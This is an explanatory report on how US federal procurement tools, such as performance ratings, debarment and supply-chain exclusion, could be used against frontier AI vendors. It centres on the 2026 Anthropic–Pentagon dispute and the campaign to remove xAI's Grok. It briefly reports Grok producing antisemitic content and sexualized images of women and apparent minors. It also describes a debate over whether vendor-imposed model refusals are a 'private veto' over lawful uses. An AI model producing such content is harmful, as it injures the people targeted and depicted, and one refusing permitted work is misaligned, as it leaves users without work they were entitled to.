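# Past performance records, suspension and debarment as levers over frontier AI vendors

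## How governments rate, suspend and bar their suppliers

Governments use past performance records, suspension and debarment to decide which companies to keep buying from. Officials record how a supplier carried out a contract, and other officials read that record before awarding the next one. If a supplier commits fraud, or fails badly enough, the government can stop giving it new business for a time. Agencies have long used these tools on builders, arms makers and consultants. A newer question is whether they also suit frontier AI vendors, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. An agency might use the tools to hold such a company to standards of safety and conduct, or use them against a company that refuses to allow a use it considers unsafe, which is the central complaint in the AI developer Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

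The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for United States federal purchasing, exists in two versions at the end of 2026. The codified version is still online, and the government's page for *Subpart 9.4*, which covers debarment and suspension, gives an effective date of 13 March 2026. Since 2025, the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has been posting a shorter rewrite part by part. Agencies adopt the rewrite through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the codified text. Virtually all federal agencies have done so, the law firm Wiley Rein reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Contracting officers therefore normally apply the rewrite, though it is not yet a final rule. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three batches of formal proposals in June. The second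 batch, on 18 September, included Part 9, which covers responsibility, suspension and debarment, with comments due by 19 October and no date given for a final version. At the start of December, Wiley Rein's tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, still listed the third batch as forthcoming.

The "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul", as the rewrite is officially named, mostly cut words and simplified the language in Part 9, because statute dictates much of that part, according to Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations*. The main section numbers on responsibility, suspension and debarment are the same in both versions, but clause numbers may change. Wiley Rein reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that the Council is considering moving every contract clause to a new subpart, so that the numbers would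 start with 52.4 instead of 52.2.

### From bid to exclusion

Suppose a software company offers an agency a tool built on a large language model. Before awarding the contract, the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) must make a responsibility determination, a finding that the bidder has the capacity, record and integrity to perform. Under the rewritten Part 9, published as *FAR Overhaul*, the burden is on the bidder, and the officer must find it nonresponsible unless there is a clear indication that it is responsible. The standards cover money, the ability to meet the schedule, past performance, business ethics, and organization and skills. The last standard includes, "as appropriate", quality assurance and safety programs for what the company will supply under the contract. An advocate of AI safety could try to build on that wording, but it would be a stretch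 to read it as covering everything an AI developer does in its own laboratory.

Two changes in this part of the text could matter. Under the codified rule, officers were to presume a bidder nonresponsible if it had recently been "seriously deficient" in performing a contract. The rewrite drops "seriously", which on its face lowers the bar, although the change may be merely editorial. Kara Sacilotto, a partner at Wiley Rein, describes the older practice, in which officers checked a bidder against the general standards and any special standards the agency had put in the solicitation under section 9.104-2. The rewrite removes that section. It would have been an obvious place to require, say, independent testing of a model before award, but an agency can presumably still require this in the contract's specifications or its criteria for choosing a winner.

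A company found nonresponsible loses one award, but the finding may also go on record. If the contract is above the simplified acquisition threshold ($350,000 since October 2025) and the reason was poor performance or poor integrity, the contracting officer must enter the finding in a database, the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System (FAPIIS), within three working days. The public can usually read it 14 days after that. Other contracting officers must consult FAPIIS before they make awards above the same threshold, but they may not reject a company solely because it has no relevant track record. This rule helps AI developers that are new to government work.

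Once the company wins and starts work, the agency writes a past performance evaluation, which rates how the contractor carried out the contract, and files it in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). Later buyers use these ratings to judge responsibility and to compare competing offers. The ratings are not public, unlike most of what officials post in FAPIIS. A low rating does not itself bar a contractor from future awards, and its effect depends on how the next contracting officer weighs it.

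Suspension is a more serious measure that temporarily bars a company from new federal awards while an investigation or legal proceeding runs. A specialist in each agency, the suspending and debarring official, makes the decision rather than the contracting officer. That official needs only "adequate evidence" of a cause and must judge that the government needs immediate protection. The company learns of the suspension only after it takes effect, and has 30 days from receiving the notice to contest it. The suspension ends after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, unless a prosecutor requests another six months. It can last longer than 18 months only if proceedings have begun.

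Debarment excludes a company from new government awards for a fixed period, generally no more than three years, after notice and a chance to respond. An official may debar a company because of a conviction or civil judgment, or because a preponderance of the evidence shows that it did one of several listed things, such as seriously breaching a government contract. The official may also act on any other cause serious enough to affect whether the government can trust the company now.

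A company that receives a notice of *proposed* debarment is immediately ineligible for new contracts, before any decision is made. The rules for grants and other non-contract funding do not exclude a company at this stage. When the FAR Council revised the suspension and debarment rules in January 2025, commenters asked it to bring the two sets of rules into line, arguing that an agency could protect itself by sending a warning letter first. The Pentagon, the General Services Administration and NASA kept immediate exclusion, as they explain in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025). Wiley Rein's alert on the change, *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule* (2025), accordingly describes the two sets of rules as harmonized "(almost)". The company has 30 days to answer a proposal, and the debarring official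 then normally has 45 days to decide. Even a case with no dispute over the facts can therefore shut a supplier out of new federal business for two and a half months, and the official may then drop the proposal.

Suspension, proposed debarment and debarment all have much the same effect. The agency lists the company in the government's online System for Award Management, and the whole executive branch must then stop soliciting its offers and awarding it contracts. The exclusion also covers grants, loans and similar funding. Agencies may let existing contracts run, but they may not extend them, exercise options, or order more than any guaranteed minimum. An agency head can make an exception by stating a "compelling reason" in writing.

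Many cases end without debarment because the company signs an administrative agreement, a settlement that keeps it eligible in return for reforms and monitoring. The official posts the agreement in FAPIIS. Sometimes an agency shuts a supplier out without using the debarment procedure, for example by repeatedly finding it nonresponsible on the same ground. Lawyers call this de facto debarment, and a supplier can challenge it because the agency skipped the notice and the hearing.

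Supply-chain exclusion, the removal of a supplier from government systems on security grounds, rests on separate statutes. Three powers are easy to confuse:

- Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) lets the Pentagon exclude sources from purchases for national security systems, to counter sabotage by an adversary.
- Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713) gives the head of any executive agency a broader power over that agency's purchases of information technology. It belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review its use.
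- The same 2018 act allows the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to issue exclusion and removal orders that bind many agencies at once.

The government has made little public use of the orders. The intelligence director's office issued the first public one on 15 September 2025 against Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. That order applied to all of the company's products and services. The rewritten FAR moves the rules on such orders from subpart 4.23 to Part 40, which brings together the security and supply-chain requirements. The June proposal keeps that arrangement, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026).

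| Tool | Who decides | Ground | How long | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating | Officials at the agency that holds the contract | How the contractor performed that contract | No bar; stays on file for later buyers | No automatic effect; any agency may weigh it |
| Non-responsibility finding | Contracting officer | Bidder fails to show capacity, record or integrity | That one purchase | One award, though later buyers may see the finding |
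| Suspension | Agency's suspending and debarring official | Adequate evidence of a serious cause, and a need to act at once | Usually up to 12 months, 18 at most unless legal proceedings begin | New awards across the executive branch; most subcontracts above $45,000, except off-the-shelf items |
| Debarment | Agency's suspending and debarring official | Conviction, civil judgment, or a serious cause on a preponderance of the evidence | Generally up to 3 years | Same as suspension |
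| Supply-chain exclusion | Pentagon leaders (section 3252); an agency head (section 4713); Homeland Security, Defense or intelligence chiefs (orders) | Security risk in the supply chain; no finding of misconduct required | No fixed term | From certain purchases by one agency to many agencies at once; can extend to subcontractors |

### Why the law calls debarment protective

Under section 9.402(b), agencies may suspend or debar only "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment". This restriction has a practical effect on the rules, even though three years without federal sales can hurt a company just as much whatever the official's reasons.

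A court can fine a contractor that falsified test reports two years ago, and nothing the company has done since will undo the offense. The debarring official decides instead whether the government would be running a risk by buying from the company today. Lawyers call this present responsibility. If the company reported the problem itself, dismissed the people involved, repaid the money and put in controls that work, the official may well decide that debarment is unnecessary. The rewritten Part 9 lists sixteen such factors and a catch-all, and many of them concern what the company did after the misconduct. No single factor is decisive. Once a cause for debarment exists, the company has to satisfy the official that it can be trusted.

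The protective purpose also limits how long a debarment lasts. An official may extend it if the government still needs protection, but not solely on the facts behind the original decision. The official may also shorten it if, for example, the company gets new owners or managers. The same purpose helps to explain why the procedure is light, which would be hard to defend if the government were openly handing out penalties. Agencies must keep the procedure "as informal as is practicable", within the bounds of fairness, and no judge has to approve the exclusion beforehand.

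The ban on punishment in section 9.402(b) could help AI vendors in at least two situations. An agency may not debar a developer to make an example of it after a dangerous incident, and a developer that has since fixed the fault has a good answer to a proposed debarment. A vendor facing exclusion because it refused a use it thought unsafe can argue that the agency is retaliating. The agency will reply that a supplier that might withhold its product at a bad moment is a present risk. Officials can nearly always find some protective reason to write down, so the ban's effect depends heavily on how closely anyone examines that reason. The ban applies to suspension and debarment, while the supply-chain statutes have their own tests.

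### How frontier models reach agencies

All these tools work most simply when governments buy directly from the company whose conduct is at issue, but governments often don't buy frontier AI this way.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. At least the OpenAI and Anthropic deals were other transaction agreements, a flexible form often used for prototypes that falls outside most of the FAR. The duty to make a responsibility determination under Part 9 applies to "proposed contracts", so it does not automatically cover these agreements. It is less clear whether a debarment would block a new one. The FAR extends debarments to "nonprocurement transactions". Its examples include grants, loans and cooperative agreements but not other transaction agreements,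 though the list is not exhaustive.

Agencies also get models through cloud platforms. Amazon's government cloud offers Anthropic's models, and Microsoft's offers OpenAI's. An agency with a cloud contract can start using a model much as it would add storage. Agencies can also buy through resellers such as Carahsoft, which hold contracts on the Federal Supply Schedule, the government's standing catalogue of pre-negotiated offers, and sell many software makers' products. Prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, build models into their own products. Palantir did this with Anthropic's Claude in late 2024, in a partnership with Amazon that served US intelligence and defense agencies.

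On all of these indirect routes, the company that signs with the government is not the one that trained the model. The contracting officer assesses the cloud company, the reseller or Palantir. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the prime contractor must generally judge whether its subcontractors are responsible, though the officer may do so itself when that serves the government's interest. FAPIIS covers prime contractors, and anything officials post about a subcontractor goes on the prime contractor's record. An agency could therefore have serious trouble with a model and record almost nothing against its developer.

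Debarment reaches further down the supply chain than ratings do. The FAR's definition of a contractor includes any company that might reasonably be expected to receive a subcontract, so an AI developer can be debarred even if it never signs a contract with an agency. Once it is debarred, other contractors may not give it a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason, which they must explain to the government in writing beforehand.

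A large exception covers commercially available off-the-shelf items, meaning products that sell in quantity on the open market and that the government buys unmodified. A standard chatbot subscription resembles such an item, but the FAR defines these items as supplies, and access to a model running on the developer's servers may be better described as a service, in which case the exception would not apply. It is also unclear whether a cloud company's standing license with a model developer, which serves thousands of private customers as well, is a "subcontract" under any particular government contract. If a debarred developer's model sat several tiers down in another company's commercial product, the duty to notify might never arise, because for commercial products it stops at the first tier of subcontractors. A supply-chain order can close this gap because it can name a company's products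 and require agencies to remove them, regardless of who sold them.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the Schedule, announced under its OneGov program that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude on similar terms to all three branches of government, and Google followed at 47 cents per agency. Prices this low help a product spread quickly, but they can also keep orders below the contract values at which safeguards apply. An officer has to check FAPIIS only before awarding a contract above $350,000, so a $1 order doesn't require a check. An officer may have checked FAPIIS before awarding the Schedule contract behind the order, but if a reseller holds that contract, any such check covered the reseller's record rather than the AI vendor's.

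## Three positions on using exclusion against AI vendors

Most people who argue about using exclusion against AI vendors hold one of three positions. Some want the government to use its buying power to enforce AI safety. Others want the government to be free to drop a vendor that limits lawful uses of its model, and to keep that vendor out of government systems altogether. A third group thinks exclusion exists only to protect the government from dishonest or failing suppliers, so nobody should use it to advance a policy, whether for AI safety or against it.

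The argument is mostly about two companies, xAI and Anthropic. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, has produced antisemitic posts and sexualized images of women. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Readers may be inclined to choose a position based on which company they trust less, so a fairer test of each argument is whether its supporters would still accept it if the two companies changed places.

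### Government should use its buying power to enforce AI safety

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) give the general version of this argument in *AI Governance through Markets*. They treat procurement as one of four ways for markets to govern AI alongside regulation, together with insurance, auditing and investor due diligence. A large enough buyer can set conditions, and sellers who want its business will change how they design and test their products. Their main example is the US military, which they call the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion. Its safety, performance and reporting requirements apply to a product from initial design to final delivery. Foreign suppliers must also meet them to sell to the Pentagon, so a standard written for one buyer can spread well beyond it.

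Tomei and colleagues also point to two existing programs that AI buyers could copy. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification sets three levels of security for contractors and checks that they comply. The US Food and Drug Administration offers a quicker route to market for a medical device whose maker can show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Similarly, an AI developer that met risk benchmarks set in advance could have an easier path to government contracts. Tomei and colleagues admit that compliance is expensive and can keep smaller companies out, and that buyers would first need measures of AI safety that work across products. They do not discuss debarment, and argue mostly for rewarding vendors that meet a standard. Anyone who wants to use exclusion has to add that a standard has little effect if failing it has no consequences.

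Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company and a reserve lieutenant colonel in the German armed forces, does take that extra step, at least for products. Allenhöfer's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (Lieber Institute, 2026) points out that engineers choose the training data, testing methods and human oversight arrangements early in development, and that changing them later is difficult and costly. A government that waits for a treaty, or for the legal review of a finished weapon, may therefore be too late to influence the design, but it can put its demands into the tender. Allenhöfer would break compliance with the law of war down into criteria that officials can verify, and exclude from the tender any product that failed to meet them. Explainability, robustness and auditability would earn a bidder extra points. The supply contract would then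 oblige the manufacturer to accept new legal reviews, and to make changes, as the system evolved.

Allenhöfer expects that if several large buyers adopted similar criteria, manufacturers would apply them across their whole international product range, much as companies outside Europe often follow European Union rules to avoid making two versions of a product. Binding national and international rules would still be necessary, but governments can already use procurement while they negotiate them.

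In the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* of 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". He gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications, in which companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also asked for changes to the state's suspension rules so that California would not contract with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Work on these measures could begin without new legislation. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026), expects that the requirements could function as regulation for any company that wants California's business. A commentary in Bloomberg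 Government, *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, calls California a market that AI vendors "can't afford to walk away from".

Vendors seem to want federal customers too, judging by their prices. The General Services Administration (2025) announced in September that agencies could have Grok for 42 cents per agency, less than any earlier OneGov offer. A company selling at that price presumably wants users and standing more than revenue, and an exclusion would threaten both.

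A campaign to get Grok out of federal use had begun four weeks earlier, on 28 August 2025, when more than 30 groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought. Most of them object to many of Trump's policies, as Axios' *Civil rights groups urge gov to drop Grok* (2025) observed, but they based their case on his order against "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. OMB's memoranda also tell agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

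Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI's Grok* lists Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, its professed doubts about the Holocaust death toll, and its description of itself as "MechaHitler". The coalition complained that xAI had released no safety testing and that no agency had published an evaluation of the model. It also wrote that government should trust no large language model until Congress passes robust regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised related concerns about the Pentagon's award to xAI in a September 2025 letter, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*.

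After the General Services Administration signed its agreement with xAI, the coalition repeated its request in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). It wrote a third time in February 2026, after Grok had generated sexualized images of women and apparent minors, about one a minute on 28 December according to some reports. *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* makes the most detailed demands. It asks OMB to suspend Grok's availability to agencies, investigate how agencies came to adopt it, require disclosure of all safety testing, and explain the legal basis on which they could still use it.

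In the first and third letters, the groups used the word "suspend" but asked agencies to withdraw one product, not to suspend or debar xAI as a company. They relied on OMB's rules about AI systems rather than on Part 9 of the FAR. Withdrawing one product is a smaller demand than debarment and probably easier to grant, because nobody would have to find that xAI itself could not be trusted with a contract.

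### Officials should be free to drop a vendor that limits lawful uses

Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and those people answer to Congress and the courts, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company. If an operation is lawful, the decision to carry it out therefore belongs to officials, and a supplier that keeps a say in it claims a power that voters never gave it. President Trump made this argument more angrily in the February post, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

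Hegseth had already made the view official on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Much of his reasoning is about speed. He describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and says the newest models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. On this reasoning, a commander who first had to ask whether a vendor's policy team approved of a mission would be at a disadvantage against an enemy who didn't.

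The public text of the memorandum sets a condition of sale, which a company can accept or refuse, and contains no threat to exclude any vendor. Hegseth clearly expected the Pentagon to change suppliers from time to time. Program managers must insist on modular systems so that they can replace one component without rebuilding everything around it.

Civilian agencies may adopt a similar condition. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration has drafted a clause under which a vendor's discretionary policies could not be grounds for its model to refuse to produce an output or analysis.

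The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, has made the fullest case outside government for using exclusion. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic challenged its exclusion under section 4713. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company cannot build world-changing technology, sell it into the defense system, market itself as indispensable, and then decide when the country may use that technology to defend itself. In August, AFPI senior fellow Joel Thayer responded to a San Francisco federal judge's ruling for Anthropic. A company "may criticize the government and decline its business," he wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), but it cannot embed itself in military systems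 and expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

On the practical side, AFPI argues that a vendor such as Anthropic creates an operational risk if it can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. If a military unit plans its work around a model and the vendor decides in the middle of a war that the work breaches its usage policy, the unit loses a tool it was counting on, even if the vendor is sincere and perhaps right. A buyer also cannot take a model apart, as it could a truck, to see what it will do, so it depends more on the vendor's cooperation. Justice Department lawyers told the San Francisco court in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

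Cancelling the Pentagon's own contract would not have removed Claude, because the model also ran on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, as Tillipman recounts. O'Neill argues that once a vendor is closely involved in national-security operations, the government may treat uncertainty, conditions and claims of a veto as serious supply-chain concerns. A reader can accept the argument up to this step and still object here, since an inconvenient supplier is different from a dangerous one. Those who hold the position think the difference is not very large in wartime.

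They can also point out that OpenAI, another leading developer, announced an agreement with the Pentagon a few hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. According to Tillipman, the agreement is based on "any lawful use" and describes its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. The government therefore interprets those limits, and the vendor is much less likely to switch off the model during an operation. OpenAI kept control of its technical safety systems, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

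The principle need not favor one political party. An article in Lawfare asks whether a future president should be able to walk away from xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. The article also questions how clear Anthropic's limits are. Intelligence agencies might need AI analysis of public information to identify real threats, and autonomous weapons might conceivably reduce casualties. Reasonable people differ on these hard questions, which is a reason to want someone accountable to answer them.

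### Exclusion should protect the buyer and should not carry policy

People who hold this position see the FAR's ban on punitive debarment as defining the purpose of exclusion. They think a government may refuse to deal with a supplier that cheats it or cannot do the work. They argue that once officials use that power to win an argument, suppliers can no longer tell what they have to do to stay eligible.

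Four trade associations argued to the D.C. Circuit that officials had turned a disagreement with Anthropic over commercial terms into a finding about national security. TechNet filed the brief, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), with the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. Many of their members sell to the Pentagon, and many use Claude, so they have a stake in the outcome.

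The associations point out that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable, because this is quicker and cheaper than paying for custom development. These products normally come with the seller's usual terms, plus any clauses the law requires. The associations argue that if an agency can respond to terms it dislikes by declaring the seller a security risk, any company could be treated the same way because of its terms. They warn that technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth having. The government could then lose good suppliers with which it has no dispute.

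The associations also object that the Pentagon took a shortcut that amounted to a de facto debarment. This burdened other companies too. Contractors use Claude to write and test software, and they often cannot tell which lines it wrote. Some reported that replacing it would take at least six months. An exclusion over a genuine security flaw would burden contractors about as much, but it would at least give the government some protection.

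The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) also oppose the punishment, though for different reasons. In the brief attached to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they write that the Pentagon "has not merely declined to sign a deal" with Anthropic but has punished the company for its stance, which they regard as protected speech about a matter of great public concern.

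Most of the brief explains why the ACLU and CDT think Anthropic was right. Military and intelligence agencies buy Americans' location and browsing records from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of where someone works, worships and travels, and can do so for a great many people at once. Much of this may be legal. When surveillance isn't clearly legal, government lawyers have sometimes approved it in secret, as they did with the warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The two groups therefore call a promise to stick to lawful uses "cold comfort".

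These two groups fit the position only in part. They don't want the government to exclude a vendor that refuses its terms, but they are glad to see the vendor advance a policy through its own terms of sale, and they would presumably welcome a government that demanded similar ones. The unusually broad group of other organizations that took Anthropic's side in June may also fit only in part, since one can oppose what happened to Anthropic and still want purchasing rules that promote AI safety. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined two other groups in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) announced a separate filing by a foundation that speaks for taxpayers.

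The case against carrying policy in either direction comes mainly from procurement scholars. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract", in which rules on surveillance and lethal targeting increasingly come from private deals between the government and single vendors. These deals bind only the companies that sign them, and the public often cannot read them. After a public backlash, OpenAI changed its surveillance terms within days, and Altman announced the new wording on social media. Tillipman also doubts that a vendor could enforce its limits. Under an ordinary federal contract, it would usually have to keep working and seek money later. Under an other transaction agreement, it has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. The vendor may be able to withdraw its model, but only after the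 government has used it in the way the vendor objected to.

Tillipman writes about the military's use of AI, but much of the reasoning also applies to safety standards. A standard that exists only in contracts does not bind a developer that never sells to the government, and the next administration can drop it. Similarly, in 2017 Congress and President Trump undid the Obama administration's attempt to enforce labor law through federal contracts. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts need to answer these questions.

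Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) reaches the same conclusion. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, published in Tech Policy Press, he objects to using emergency and supply-chain powers to "force a company to accept contractual terms it has rejected". But according to ITIF's summary of the article (ITIF, 2026), he argues that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should decide the limits of surveillance and autonomous weapons.

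*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a comment on Hegseth's memorandum, warns that the Pentagon is giving officials more authority to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the purchasing workforce. The comment treats this combination as a risk to the integrity of procurement. A safety policy that relied on the judgment of the same depleted workforce would have much the same problem.

### Where the positions overlap

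All three camps accept that an agency may choose another vendor. Public Citizen's coalition wants agencies to stop using Grok, and AFPI thinks the Pentagon is entitled to stop using Claude. The ACLU and CDT object to punishment, but do not claim that Anthropic had a right to the contract. Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco, wrote in March that if the chain of command was the real concern, "the Department of War could just stop using Claude". Her order left the Pentagon free to use other AI providers, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*.

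This agreement is narrower than it looks, because an agency can choose another vendor in several ways. It can let a contract lapse, which hardly anyone would object to. It can write a requirement that only some vendors will meet. Or it can order all its contractors to remove a company's product from their work, which is what most of the dispute is about. The second option is awkward for everybody. An any-lawful-use term excludes a vendor that insists on usage restrictions, just as a safety certification excludes a vendor that won't test its models. Neither requires an official to find that the company is dishonest or incompetent. Tillipman thinks this is a poor way to make policy, which is different from saying that an agency may not do it.

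Like Hegseth, supporters of safety enforcement treat the terms of a purchase as a proper way to pursue a policy. The January memorandum orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" and makes them a primary criterion for buying models. The coalition against Grok relies on a presidential order with a very similar aim. The two sides disagree about which policy a purchase should serve and which models meet the test.

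California's order partly fits two of these positions. Newsom wants state contracts to promote civil rights, but he also tells the state's chief information security officer to review new federal supply-chain designations. If the officer finds one improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) that this could make California an alternative customer for a vendor that Washington has labeled a risk, although a legal challenge is possible. The planned suspension reforms would apply only after a court had ruled against a company, which partly answers the objection that officials punish first and find reasons later.

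Some of the arguments look weaker if the companies are swapped. Groups that want OMB to remove Grok for breaking federal AI rules probably would not welcome OMB removing Claude because its refusals broke the same rules. AFPI's supporters might have doubts about a president labeling xAI a supply-chain risk for declining to help with civil rights cases. The view that exclusion should not be used to pursue policy goals holds up better because it applies the same way in both cases. Its drawback is that, until Congress acts, a government that buys a badly tested model has fewer ways to make the developer improve.

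### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and parts of them are factual enough for evidence to help.

1. **What do the records capture?** Buyers who want to reward safe developers need records that tell them which developers are safe. If past performance evaluations mostly cover cost, schedule and service, an agency could rate a vendor highly while knowing very little about its models.

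2. **What does the law count as a ground for exclusion?** A company might release a dangerous model and still perform every government contract honestly and on time. It might also refuse a use that the government considers essential. Officials would have to connect either kind of conduct to the company's present responsibility before they could debar it.

3. **Can a government do without a supplier it relies on?** A threat to exclude a vendor is not worth much if officials can't afford to carry it out. Dependence also supports the fear of a private veto, because a refusal does more harm when the buyer has nowhere else to go.

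4. **Do legal safeguards stop abuse?** If courts and procedures reliably catch officials who invent a security reason, it is less dangerous to give those officials broad powers, whichever policy they favor. If the safeguards are slow, or don't apply to the statute that an agency chooses, there is a stronger case for keeping exclusion narrow.

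## What performance records show about an AI vendor

Officials deciding whether to buy from an AI vendor can check how its earlier government contracts went in CPARS, the federal database of past performance evaluations. But many frontier AI sales never lead to an evaluation of the company that built the model. When there is an evaluation, the evaluators compare the work with the contract, so it contains little about safety unless the contract included safety requirements.

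### How an agency rates a contractor

The FAR's *Subpart 42.15* (2026) requires agencies to evaluate performance on each contract worth more than the simplified acquisition threshold of $350,000, and on each Federal Supply Schedule order above that amount. The requirement also covers a smaller contract if a later modification raises its value above the threshold. Officials write an evaluation at least once a year and when the work ends.

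Each agency decides who writes the evaluation, and if it hasn't decided, the contracting officer is responsible. The writer normally asks the technical, contracting and program offices for their views, and sometimes the people who use the product. The evaluation has six factors: technical quality, cost control, schedule, management or business relations, subcontracting to small businesses, and a catch-all for matters such as unpaid taxes and terminated contracts. Cost control does not apply to a fixed-price contract, and the small business factor applies only if the contractor was required to have a subcontracting plan. The evaluation of a fixed-price software subscription can therefore be limited to technical quality, schedule, management or business relations, and the catch-all.

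The evaluator gives each factor one of five ratings and writes a narrative to support it.

| Rating | What it means | What the evaluator should show |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Meets the requirements and exceeds many of them | Several significant events that benefited the government, or one very large benefit |
| Very good | Meets the requirements and exceeds some of them | One significant event that benefited the government |
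| Satisfactory | Meets the requirements | Only minor problems, or major ones that the contractor overcame without affecting the contract |
| Marginal | Misses some requirements, with a serious problem not yet properly fixed | A significant event that the contractor had trouble overcoming, and its effect on the government |
| Unsatisfactory | Misses most requirements, with timely recovery unlikely | Several such events, or one very serious problem |

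Satisfactory is the easiest rating to defend. An official who gives a higher rating has to identify events that helped the government, and one who gives a lower rating should cite both the problem and the letter or report that told the contractor about it. A busy official may well choose Satisfactory to avoid this work, and a later buyer then learns only that nobody documented anything very good or very bad.

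The contractor has 14 days to comment on an evaluation. After that, officials choosing suppliers can read it whether or not the contractor has replied, although the agency must add any late comments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the "Past Performance" of Federal Contractors*, the Congress of 2011 to 2013 set this short deadline and told the Pentagon and the FAR Council to find ways to make evaluations timely, accurate and complete. Lawmakers presumably thought too many evaluations fell short.

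Contractors previously had at least 30 days to respond to an evaluation, and almost everyone who commented on the new rule complained about the change. One commenter cited Pentagon figures for fiscal 2010 to 2012, published in a rulemaking notice on GovInfo. Contractors had responded to 43 percent of evaluations within 14 days, taken longer on 39 percent and not responded to 19 percent. Some of the slower contractors could no doubt have responded sooner if required.

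If the contractor disagrees with a rating, an official above the contracting officer reviews it, but the agency makes the final decision. The law firm PilieroMazza, which represents contractors in these disputes, argues that the reviewer usually belongs to the same contracting team and may share its bias. The firm proposes sending contested ratings to an independent panel, withholding them from buyers until the dispute ends, and requiring evaluators to cite the contract clause behind each criticism. A contractor can also bring a legal claim, but it may lose several awards before getting a ruling.

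Only government personnel and the contractor may see a completed evaluation for as long as officials can use it to choose suppliers. Buyers must consider evaluations for three years after the work ends, or six for construction and architecture. PilieroMazza warns that a company can lose a close competition because of one bad entry. But a frontier AI vendor may replace its main model several times in three years, so a buyer could be reading about a product the vendor no longer sells.

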